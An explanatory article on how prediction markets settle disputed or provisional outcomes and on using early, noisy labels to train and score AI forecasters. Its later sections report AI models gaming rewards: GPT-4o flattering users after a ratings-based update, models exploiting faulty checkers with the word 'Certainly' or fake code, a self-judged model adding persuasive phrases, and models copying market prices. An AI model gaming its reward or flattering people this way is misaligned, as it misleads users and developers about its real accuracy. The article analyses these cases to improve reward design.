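A resolver can reject a correct first report because it came too early. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes a case from a Sunday in July 2025. Denny Hamlin crossed the line first in a NASCAR race at 6:58 p.m. A minute later, a trader proposed answers to all 40 of Polymarket's contracts on the race, one for each driver, and put up a $750 bond behind each. NASCAR inspected the cars and confirmed Hamlin's win at 8:26, and at 8:27 other users disputed every proposal.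 UMA's voters unanimously ruled the proposals "too early", and the trader lost about $30,000 on a market worth about $10,000.

The answer was accurate and official by the time anyone objected, so the voters were judging only whether it had been official at 6:59. NASCAR sometimes changes a result after the finish. In July 2022, Hamlin finished first at Pocono, but inspectors disqualified him and the runner-up, and the win went to Chase Elliott, who had come third. But CryptoSlate reports that UMA's documentation called only for an "authoritative public source", and NASCAR's leaderboard carried no warning that the order was provisional. Polymarket Guide says that proposers should know a source's practices even when the market's rules don't mention them. Caution about provisional results was reasonable, but a sentence in the rules would have been a simpler way to convey it.

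The ruling also fits a principle that the guide states for the opposite situation. If the evidence was sufficient when somebody proposed an answer, contradictory evidence that emerges later does not invalidate the proposal. In both situations, voters judge a proposal by the evidence available when somebody made it, which gives proposers a clear test. Voters can therefore reject a correct answer because of its timing, so a developer who reads a rejected proposal as a wrong answer would record that Hamlin lost.

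Some markets treat a provisional figure as final once the next one appears. For a question about the highest temperature in London on June 27, proposers must wait for the first hourly reading of June 28, according to the guide. Questions about approval ratings work the same way.

### One clause, two standards

Many rules accept press reports in place of official confirmation. Ask Magnus' *Resolution Criteria and Use of Reporting Sources*, a guide for traders, distinguishes rules that accept only a named source, rules that accept a consensus of credible reporting, and rules that accept either. The rules for the Detroit Grand Prix and the New York mayoral primary both accepted either, but only the primary resolved on press reports.

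The difference has some justification. Stewards can take away a victory after a race, as they did at Pocono. A ranked-choice primary can also change as officials redistribute votes, but Andrew Cuomo conceded to Zohran Mamdani on election night, a week before the city published its ranked-choice count. The wording also differed slightly, since New York's rule named the first announcement of results as its source and Detroit's named official information. Finally, nobody disputed the New York proposal, so the voters who settle disputes never ruled on it, whereas they did rule on Detroit.

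But both texts plainly allowed a press consensus, and a proposer in Detroit who relied on that clause did what it permitted. If race results need a stricter standard, the rule for the race should state it. The precedents would not have helped the proposer much either. Polymarket Guide cites the New York market both as an election that needs official results and as an example of early resolution by press consensus. It adds that voters may resolve a market early when it is already trading near 99.8%, which makes the price evidence that the answer is final. On balance, the guide's complaint of inconsistency still seems right. The New York answer stood because nobody objected, which is a poor reason to hold two similar records to different standards of proof.

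Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election specified its press sources more precisely. *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* (Lake, 2024) quotes the rule, which said the market would resolve when the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the election for the same candidate. If they had not done so by the inauguration in January, the market would pay out on whoever took office. All three called the race for Donald Trump, and Polymarket paid out the day after the election.

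A resolver can check that rule without deciding what counts as a consensus, and requiring unanimity guards against a hasty call. In 2000, NBC and Fox declared George W. Bush the winner overnight and then withdrew the call, but the Associated Press had held back, so the rule would have kept the market open. But the rule had no revision window, so a retraction by all three after payment would have changed nothing. Polymarket also opened a separate market on who would be inaugurated, which let traders choose between the early answer and the later one. On November 4, Trump was at 56% in that market and 58% in the election market.

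The Federal Register is at the slow end of this range. Polymarket Guide reports that voters counting a president's executive orders have insisted on entries in the Register, although the White House website often has an accurate count sooner. The Register's advantage is that its staff number the executive orders, whereas the White House publishes them alongside proclamations and memoranda. But the Register can lag by more than a week. Trump signed his order on birthright citizenship on January 20, 2025, and the Register printed it on January 29, too late to count in a market with the next-day noon deadline. Forecasters on such a market therefore have to predict when orders will be published as well as what the president will decide.

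### Strategy sells 32 bitcoin

All of these rules had a deadline for evidence, either written or customary. The largest dispute of this kind in 2026 arose because its rules had no such deadline.

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds more than 840,000 bitcoin and had not disclosed a sale since 2022. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the company would sell any by various dates. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* preserves the wording from before the dispute. A contract would resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. on the date in the contract's title, and otherwise to No. The primary sources were information from the company and on-chain data (the public ledger of bitcoin transfers), but a consensus of credible reporting could also be used.

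Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, says the company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The sale was complete by 4:00 p.m. on May 31, when the reporting period ended, almost eight hours before the May contract's deadline. The news came out about eight hours after the deadline, when The Block published *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) at 8:09 a.m. on June 1.

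People could still trade the May contract. Galaxy (2026), an investment firm that held Yes shares, gives the fullest account of the day. Yes rose from 10 cents to about 80, and one trader bought roughly 700,000 shares at around 76 cents. At 1:00 p.m. Polymarket added a note to the rules stating that no accepted source had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Two successive proposals of No were disputed, and on June 3 UMA's token holders voted for No. By then the June 30 and December 31 contracts had resolved to Yes without dispute, based on the same filing. Galaxy put trading in the May contract at $301 million, while other reports give lower figures.

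*Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross, 2026) sets out the case for resolving the market to Yes. The rule's deadline applies to the sale, and nothing in the text requires an announcement. The company, a primary source, dated the sale inside the window. One trader wrote, "A sale date and a disclosure date are not the same thing." Another argued that if proof had to exist by May 31, the market should have closed that night, yet it was still open when the filing appeared. Cross also quotes Polymarket's documentation, which says that clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question".

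The voters' case for No was simpler. According to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), some token holders pointed out that the announcement came after the deadline. Galaxy rejected the ruling but acknowledged a good-faith version of this argument, that a market can't resolve on information that did not exist at its cutoff. There is also a practical concern that a company may reveal a sale months later, so a resolver who has to allow for late proof can never safely declare No. Coin Insider's *Polymarket Splits Strategy BTC Sale Markets* (2026) observes that the rules did not say whether proof had to exist before the deadline or could come later, which meant that somebody had to set a deadline for evidence.

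The evidence deadline could still have been later than the event deadline. May 31 was a Sunday, and Strategy usually reported its bitcoin dealings on Mondays, so waiting one working day would have been enough. The earthquake markets already allowed the record to appear after the event deadline. Polymarket Guide also distinguishes the two deadlines in general, but it requires a "defined grace period", which the Strategy contract lacked.

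The guide's principle about the timing of proposals is also relevant here, so the order of events matters. Protos places the first proposal of No before anyone had noticed the filing, while Galaxy places it after Polymarket's note. If Protos is right, the first proposal was defensible, because no source had yet reported a sale. But the second proposal came after the filing on either account. Under the guide, voters must consider all the evidence if nobody proposed an answer before contradictory evidence emerged, and by then the evidence included the company's own statement that it had sold.

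Yes therefore seems the better reading of the original text. The argument for No rests on a real omission, but Polymarket filled it after the evidence had arrived and traders had acted on it. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that two holders of Yes shares sued in New York on July 3, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices. Galaxy proposes that each market state at the outset whether it concerns an event or its confirmation, and that later clarifications not change that choice.

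Together, the two rulings would also mislead a model. A No for May 31 and a Yes for June 30 suggest that Strategy sold its bitcoin in June, but the company's filing shows that it sold in May. The labels are consistent only as answers to a different question, whether public proof of a sale existed by each date. A developer who wanted to keep the labels would have to rewrite both prompts to ask that question.

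### When an official statistic changes sign

In the Strategy case the facts stayed the same and only the date of the proof was in dispute. With economic statistics the official answer can itself change several times. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates each month's change in employment from a survey of employers. Some employers reply late, so the Bureau revises the estimate in each of the next two months, and it revises the series again once a year against tax records. Its figures for June 2025 moved a long way:

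| Published | Change in jobs, June 2025 | More than 100,000 added? | Any jobs added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2025 | +147,000 | Yes | Yes |
| August 1, 2025 | +14,000 | No | Yes |
| September 5, 2025 | −13,000 | No | No |

All three figures are official, and each was the Bureau's best estimate when it was published. Suppose a developer trains a model on the question "Did US employers add jobs in June 2025?" The answer "Yes" earns a reward of 1 if the data set dates from August, but 0 if it dates from late September. Neither data set contains a copying error, and each would have matched the Bureau's website on the day it was collected.

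For a forecaster the choice of version changes the best probability to report, as an invented example shows. Imagine that before any figure comes out, a forecaster expects the first estimate to be a gain of 120,000, with a standard deviation of 60,000. It also expects later revisions to average zero, with a standard deviation of 50,000, and to be unrelated to the first estimate. If both follow a normal distribution, the probability that the first estimate shows any gain is

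Φ(120/60) = Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%,

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The revised figure has the same average but a wider spread, √(60² + 50²) ≈ 78 thousand, so the probability that it shows a gain is

Φ(120/78) ≈ 93.8%.

The chance of a No answer is 2.3% in one case and 6.2% in the other, although the forecaster's view of the economy is the same.

Suppose two forecasters share these beliefs, but one reports 98% because it expects to be scored on the first estimate, and the other reports 94% because it expects to be scored on the revised figure. Their log penalties are 0.02 and 0.06 against the July figure, so the first forecaster does better. Against the September figure the penalties are 3.91 and 2.81, so the second does better. Anyone who chooses the version after seeing the forecasts can therefore choose which forecaster wins. A developer comparing its own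 model with a rival's could do this unknowingly by rerunning the comparison on a later download.

If the scorer hasn't fixed which version of the data counts, a forecaster's best answer is an average of 97.7% and 93.8%, weighted by how likely it thinks each version is to be used. Its answer is then partly a guess about the scorer, so the question should name the version before anyone forecasts. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a question on British growth that asked about the first estimate, and Kalshi's unemployment terms exclude later revisions.

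An evaluator who fixes the version must still choose which one. The first estimate comes soonest and is the figure people react to when it is published. But a model trained on first estimates learns to predict the Bureau's early reports, including any tendency for them to run too high or too low. A later version is usually closer to what happened in the labour market, but the reward takes longer to arrive. An evaluator can also score a forecast against whatever the source shows on the day of scoring, as the benchmark ForecastBench does, though the standard may then change between scorings. A sensible compromise is to name a date in advance, such as "as the Bureau's table shows the figure on September 30, 2025".

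For questions about the past, the right version of a figure depends on what the user is asking. Someone who asks today whether employment rose in June 2025 presumably wants the best current estimate, but someone who asks why share prices moved on July 3 needs the figure investors saw that morning. A model cannot learn this difference from a data set that stores only the numbers, so each figure needs its publication date beside it.

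The evidence given to a forecaster needs the same treatment as the answer. In late June 2025 the Bureau's published figure for May was a gain of 139,000 jobs, but by September it had been revised to 19,000. If a developer tests a model on the June question but supplies the September table, the model sees a sign of weakness that no forecaster had at the time, and its score will be better than it could have achieved in June. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's ALFRED archive shows many economic series as they stood on past dates, so for those series a developer can reconstruct what a forecaster would have seen.

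## Scoring a model before the official answer arrives

The most accurate version of a record is usually the last to appear, and a developer can't always wait for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* says the gold standard for testing a forecaster is to run it on open questions and score it once they resolve. That takes more than a year for a question about next year's inflation, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. A market price or a user's rating is available much sooner, but a model may match either one without being right about the question.

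Wang and colleagues avoid the wait by posing each question as of an earlier date and letting the agent read only pages from before that date. The official answer already exists, so they can score the agent immediately. But the answer can leak if the outcome is in the model's training data or if an archived page contains a later edit that reveals it. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, prevents leakage by asking only about future events, so it has to deal with the delay before official answers arrive.

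### How ForecastBench treats open questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. A program writes the "dataset questions" by filling templates with data series, such as share prices or monthly counts of protests. Each question asks for forecasts at several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. As each date passes, the benchmark scores the forecast for that date against the latest data.

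ForecastBench's "market questions" come from forecasting platforms, and some stay open for years. While a question was open, ForecastBench gave the model an interim score of (f − c)², where f is the model's forecast and c is the crowd's forecast from the previous day. Once the platform declared an answer, ForecastBench replaced the interim score with the ordinary Brier score against that answer. Karger and colleagues justified the interim score by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as resolution approaches.

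In 2024, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) beat every model on ForecastBench, and the best models did about as well as the median member of the public. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time (lower is better). By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* counted several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, had already objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the people and the AI systems had answered entirely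 different questions.

The adjusted score is meant to allow for such differences. For a market question it is

(f − y)² − (m − y)² + C,

where y is the outcome, m is the market price on the day the forecast was due, and C is the average of (m − y)² across questions. A forecaster therefore loses less for a miss that the market also made. The extra terms do not depend on f, so, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes, the adjustment does not affect whether the score is proper. In March 2026 the leaderboard began converting the average into the same 0–100 index that Wang and colleagues use.

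The main leaderboard no longer seems to use the interim score. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark's code and data and reproduced the superforecasters' published market score of 75.6 from their 57 resolved questions alone. The original method would also have counted any questions still open.

New systems now wait 50 days for a place on that leaderboard. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them after about ten days, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, and leaves out market questions. ForecastBench thus gets its early results from questions that resolve quickly instead of from provisional answers to slow ones. This avoids relying on the crowd, but the early ranking is weak evidence of how well a system judges one-off events such as wars and elections.

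### What the interim score rewards

The original interim score is still worth examining, because a developer who trains a forecaster on open questions might well adopt it. Suppose an event has a true probability p. A forecaster who reports f then has an expected final Brier score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. The interim score, (f − c)², is zero when f equals c, and p does not appear in it at all. With a true probability of 0.8 and a crowd at 0.5, the two scores rank forecasters in opposite orders:

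| Forecast | Interim score | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The better forecaster scores worse until the question resolves. A leaderboard can correct this later by rescoring, but by then a training program has already moved the model's forecasts towards 0.5.

Some algebra gives the conditions under which the interim score would still work:

(f − c)² = (f − p)² + (c − p)² − 2(f − p)(c − p).

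The first term is the forecaster's own error, which the developer wants to measure. The second is the crowd's error, which is the same for everyone. The last term improves the score of anyone who errs in the same direction as the crowd. This term averages to zero over many questions if a forecaster's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, and the interim score then ranks such forecasters correctly. A model that has never seen the price and relies on different evidence may come close to meeting this condition, but a model that copies the price fails it completely because its errors are the same as the crowd's.

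It also helps to use a market price from well after the forecast. Suppose that price reflects everything the forecaster knew and is well calibrated, so that events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time. Then the forecaster's best guess at the price is the same as its best guess at the event's probability, and it gains nothing by reporting anything else. This assumption is reasonable for a busy market a few days after a public announcement. It is much less reasonable for a question with a dozen participants, or when the forecaster has found something that traders never notice.

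### When the model has seen the price

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard gives models the market price in the prompt, usually as it stood ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated this price. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Waiting for the official answer does not solve this problem, because the price is usually a good forecast and copying it earns a good final score.

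In August 2026, Dominus calculated that submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the index. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying would have.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the due date, which was ten days more recent than the price in the prompt. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price and none did significantly better. The two strongest, a system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median, beat it only when tested individually. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since an entrant with search tools might have reached the same figure independently.

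A market price is therefore a useful baseline for a model's forecasts, even when it is a poor substitute for the answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses market prices as a baseline in another benchmark, Prophet Arena, because the same event can be uncertain a week ahead and almost settled on the day. The benchmark also excludes forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

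### Labels that are wrong at random

Other fast signals give a yes-or-no label instead of a probability. An early news report does this, as does an automated resolver, whose error rate depends on the task. As noted earlier, if each label has the same probability e of being wrong, the best report moves from p to

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

The first term covers events that happen and get the right label, and the second covers events that don't happen and get the wrong one. With e at 5%, a forecaster who correctly believes an event is 99% likely should report 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%. Even a certain event doesn't justify a report above 95%. The distortion is worse for rare dangers. If the true risk is one in a thousand, the forecaster should report about 5.1%, which is about fifty times too high.

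A forecaster who ignores the faulty labels and keeps reporting 99% scores worse than one who reports 94.1%, by an average of only 0.0024 under the Brier score but 0.057 under the log score. A log score therefore puts much more pressure on a model to learn the resolver's error rate.

Random flips do preserve the order of forecasts as long as e is below one half, because a likelier event still gets a higher q. A developer who knows e can also undo the damage by rearranging the formula: (0.941 − 0.05) / 0.90 gives back 0.99. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a more general version with separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. If μ is the chance that a true Yes becomes a No, and ν the chance that a true No becomes a Yes, then

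q = (1 − μ − ν)p + ν.

A resolver that relies on press reports might miss one real event in ten (μ = 0.1) and never invent one (ν = 0). Every best report would then shrink by a tenth of its value, and a model trained on the labels would systematically underestimate how often events happen. Pan and colleagues point out that these error rates also vary from item to item, and that a developer generally can't work them out from the faulty labels alone.

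### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

A systematic error, such as a resolver's trust in first headlines, is harder to deal with than a random one. The risk is greatest when the error depends on the model's own output, as it can with a rating, because the model can then learn to trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

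OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

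A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, so the ratings contained real information. But some users approve of an answer because it agrees with them, and a model can agree with users in almost any conversation. So even if the ratings were right most of the time, they could still have pushed the model in a bad direction.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. Results on its standard evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy directly. The user trials were a weak safeguard because they measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem, since the update combined several changes and OpenAI did not publish a test of the ratings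 alone.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how much random error a 0-or-1 reward can contain before training stops improving accuracy. Their measure, J, is the share of correct answers that earn the reward minus the share of incorrect answers that earn it. A checker that rewards 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.6. Their mathematical model predicts that training improves accuracy whenever J is above zero, though more slowly as J falls, and reduces accuracy when J is below zero. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, J is 1 − 2e, so the limit on e is again one half. Experiments on Python programming tasks showed the same reversal at J = 0.

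The title refers to the prediction that noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final performance. Training budgets are limited, though, so slower learning often means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones. With clean rewards it reached 20.8.

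Some models still learn when many labels are wrong. In another experiment in the review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar variation with a more realistic kind of error, in which the model's own most frequent wrong answer replaced the correct one. Up to 30% of such labels did little harm in most settings. Qwen tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, whereas Llama's performance declined at 50%. A rising reward is not evidence that the labels are correct, because Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as quickly with corrupted labels as with correct ones, apparently because the model was memorising the labels.

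Other work has overturned the most optimistic findings. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the claim that models could learn almost as well from data in which every label was wrong, and found that the data included correct labels. When they trained models on labels that were all wrong, the models did 8–10% worse on mathematics than with clean data. In a task that involves turning questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated reports that Qwen improved even under rewards unrelated to correctness, and traced the gains to benchmark problems that the model had memorised. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave consistent improvement.

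The clearest evidence on exploitable errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and then added faults to the checker one at a time. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a fault that rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model stopped using that format.

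Checker faults that accepted wrong answers did more damage. In one run, the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with it, and because nearly every attempt then earned the reward, there was little pressure to improve its arithmetic. In another run, where the word was "python", the model began writing fake code with invented results instead of working out the sum. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

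Such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so an audit before training might well approve a checker that later ruins the model. A developer who audits a fast signal only once, on an untrained model's outputs, runs the same risk.

Some reward errors do no harm, and a few may even help. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, unit tests that passed some bad programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on separate tests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such cases in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If a model often writes half-right answers and rarely writes fully right ones, an accurate reward that gives partial credit can train it to favor the half-right answers, possibly for a long time. A reward that wrongly gives those answers no credit can lead the model to fully right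 answers sooner.

Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on outputs the model almost never produces have little effect. This is compatible with the "python" result because the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training and weakens rapidly as training continues, so an output that is rare at first may still become common. The proofs concern a simplified model with a single prompt, but they support the practical conclusion that the same fast signal can be safe for one model and harmful for another that initially tends to produce different outputs.

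### Correcting many fast labels with a few official ones

A developer who can afford only a few official answers can use them to measure how wrong the fast ones are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the statistics for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a fast resolver grades 1,000 of a model's answers and marks 80% correct. The developer then draws a separate random sample of 100 answers and obtains both grades for each. The fast resolver marks 81% of them correct and the official record 76%, so the fast grades are about five points too generous. The corrected estimate is

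80% − (81% − 76%) = 75%.

If F is the fast grade and Y the official one, each recorded as 1 or 0, and there are N fast-only answers and n audited ones, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

The first term is small when fast grades are plentiful. The second depends on how often the two grades disagree, which the averages of 81% and 76% do not reveal. The five-point gap could come from five disagreements in the same direction, or from fifteen, of which ten went one way and five the other. The standard error, the square root of the variance, differs accordingly:

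| Disagreements among 100 audited answers | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 points |
| 15 | 4.0 points |
| 25 | 5.1 points |
| Official grades alone, fast grades ignored | 4.3 points |

With five disagreements, the 100 official answers and the fast grades together give about as precise an estimate as 287 official answers would on their own. With 25, the developer would have done better to ignore the fast grades. A later version of the method, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, avoids this by giving the fast grades less weight when they are less informative.

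The correction fails if the audited answers are not a random sample. Suppose the fast grades are too generous by 2 points on the uncontested nine-tenths of questions and by 32 points on the contested tenth. The overall bias is still 5 points, and the right estimate is still 75%. An auditor who checks only contested questions will subtract 32 points and report 48%, and one who checks only uncontested questions will report 78%. The variance formula does not reveal this error in either case. The auditor may deliberately check more of the contested questions, but must then know each question's chance of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that chance.

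This matters for prediction markets, where close scrutiny tends to follow a dispute. The official answers that arrive first are also a biased sample. A question such as "Will the two countries sign a treaty by December 31?" can resolve to Yes in March, but it usually can't resolve to No until the deadline. So in June, nearly all the official answers to such questions will be Yes. A developer who used them to correct the fast labels would conclude that those labels underestimated how often treaties get signed.

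Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, which is enough for a benchmark score, but training needs a reward for each output. Pan and colleagues adapt the idea to training. They use a small set of clean labels to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong, then adjust the training formula to compensate. This removes the bias exactly only if the estimates are right.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a simpler method in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics by asking the same model "Is the answer correct?" instead of checking its answers. The reward increased with the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. With much longer training, however, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add phrases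 such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the same phrases worked on most of them.

A small number of true answers did prevent it. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1% it declined only slightly. This is encouraging, but the evaluator in these runs was the model being trained, so the true answers may have worked partly by preserving its ability to judge correctness. Human raters would not change in that way, so 1% might not be enough to stop a model from learning to flatter them.

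### How long to wait

The choice of signal involves a trade-off between delay, error and the opportunities it gives a model to exploit it:

| Signal | Usual delay | Typical error | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | Seconds | Favours agreeable answers | By pleasing the user |
| Crowd forecast | Up to a day | Misses what traders don't know | By copying the price |
| First news report | Minutes to days | Premature or incomplete | By predicting headlines instead of events |
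| Official record | Hours to years | Silent, revised or captured source | By predicting announcements instead of events |

Training benefits from fast, plentiful labels, so a moderate rate of random error is often acceptable. Exploitable errors are unacceptable even when they are rare, because the model will search for them over many thousands of attempts. A developer can reasonably train a forecaster on early labels that the forecaster's output cannot influence. If the reward uses a crowd price, the price should date from after the forecast, and the model should have no access to earlier prices. If the reward uses ratings, the developer should limit their weight and separately measure the behaviour they might encourage.

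Evaluation can usually wait longer than training for the official answer. A leaderboard can publish a provisional score and replace it later, as ForecastBench originally did, but the effect of one bad reward is hard to remove from a trained model. However, a small error matters more in an evaluation, because random errors that would only slow training can change which of two close competitors ranks first.

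A good evaluation score can make a bad reward. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced ForecastBench's 0–100 index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and described it as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index equals 100 × (1 − |f − y|), where f is the forecast and y is the outcome (0 or 1). That formula is not strictly proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who reports 80% can expect 68 points on that question, while one who reports 100% can expect 80. The flaw does not affect ForecastBench's rankings, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before converting them. But using the index as the reward for each question would train a model to exaggerate its confidence.

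The official answers that arrive during training are probably most valuable if the developer keeps some of them out of the reward. Scoring successive versions of the model against a random sample of those answers would reveal the pattern Rentschler and Roberts saw, in which the fast reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. The developer could then stop training or return to an earlier version before release.

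## Invalid, void and missing outcomes

Some questions never get an official answer. The responsible body may not publish one, or events may turn out in a way the question's wording did not allow for. A prediction market must still pay its traders, and every payment rule gives some of them a reason to want the question to go unanswered. A developer can leave such questions out of a training set, but this can bias the set, as can keeping them with the wrong label.

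### Four situations that can pass for "no"

When nobody can show that an event happened, it is tempting to record "No". But that answer is correct in only one of these situations:

| Answer | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The evidence is in, and the event did not qualify | US unemployment above 4.3% in January 2026 |
| Too early | The evidence may still arrive | Denny Hamlin's NASCAR win, a minute after the finish |
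| Cannot be known | The question is clear, but adequate evidence will never arrive | The official US inflation rate for October 2025 |
| Badly asked | The facts are clear, but the wording does not fit them | The sole winner of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which two players shared |

UMA's standard format for yes-or-no questions has four possible answers: 0 for No, 1 for Yes, 0.5 when neither is right, and a special code for "too early". On Polymarket, an answer of 0.5 pays 50 cents on every share, so traders call it 50-50. If the answer is "too early", nobody is paid, the market waits for a new proposal, and the premature proposer loses the bond.

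The separate code matters most for questions with a deadline, which can often resolve to Yes before the deadline but not to No. If voters could choose only Yes, No or 50-50, they would have to give a false answer to a premature proposal.

UMA's 0.5 covers both unknowable answers and faulty questions, which Metaculus has separated since April 2023. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when reality is unclear, perhaps because reports conflict or a data source has vanished, and as Annulled when reality is clear but the question didn't account for it. Forecasters receive no score in either case. The distinction is useful to a developer because rewriting can often repair an annulled question but can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. For example, Metaculus asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, then found that the feature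 had existed before the question opened. A developer could rewrite that prompt and use it.

Metaculus also annuls some questions by design. It publishes conditional pairs, such as whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today and whether it will rain tomorrow if it does not rain today. Once today's weather is known, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition was not met. Dropping that question is correct because its forecast applied only if the condition was met.

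Many contracts avoid invalid, void and missing outcomes with a clause that the market will "otherwise" resolve to No, so missing evidence counts as a No. TradeSports' North Korean missile contract worked this way.

### Who gains from a failed question

Suppose one trader buys a Yes share at 60 cents and another buys the matching No share at 40. News then pushes Yes up to 90 and No down to 10, after which somebody discovers a fault in the question. What each trader receives depends on the rule:

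| Rule | Yes share pays | No share pays | Who gains from seeking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payout | 50 | 50 | Holders of the cheaper outcome |
| Refund | 60 | 40 | Anyone whose shares have lost value |
| Last traded price | 90 | 10 | Anyone who can move the last trade, or who expects the price to turn against them |
| Judged probability, here 70% | 70 | 30 | Anyone who expects the judge to be kinder than the market |
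| Fallback source or formula | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | The side that the substitute favours |
| Invalid as a tradable outcome | 0 | 0 | Holders of Invalid shares, which pay 100 |

The No holder could sell for 10 cents a share. Compared with selling, a ruling that the question is faulty would earn that trader 40 cents more per share under equal payout and 30 cents more under a refund.

Resolving a Manifold question as N/A reverses every trade, including those of people who have already sold at a profit. This seems fair when the question misled everyone, but it also cancels the gains of people who forecast well. Question writers usually resolve their own questions and may bet on them, so a writer who was losing would have an incentive to choose N/A to recover their losses. Manifold also allows a question to resolve to a percentage, which somebody then has to justify.

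Settling at the last price is in theory the most neutral choice, since holders receive what they could have got by selling a moment earlier. But a single small trade can set the price for millions of shares. An average over several hours would be harder to move.

A fallback source avoids annulment. If a source is defunct or inadequate, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent unless the question forbids this. The incentives are weakest when the question names the substitute before anyone knows whom it will favour. A resolver who picks the substitute afterwards is in a similar position to a judge choosing a probability.

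### Augur's faulty questions

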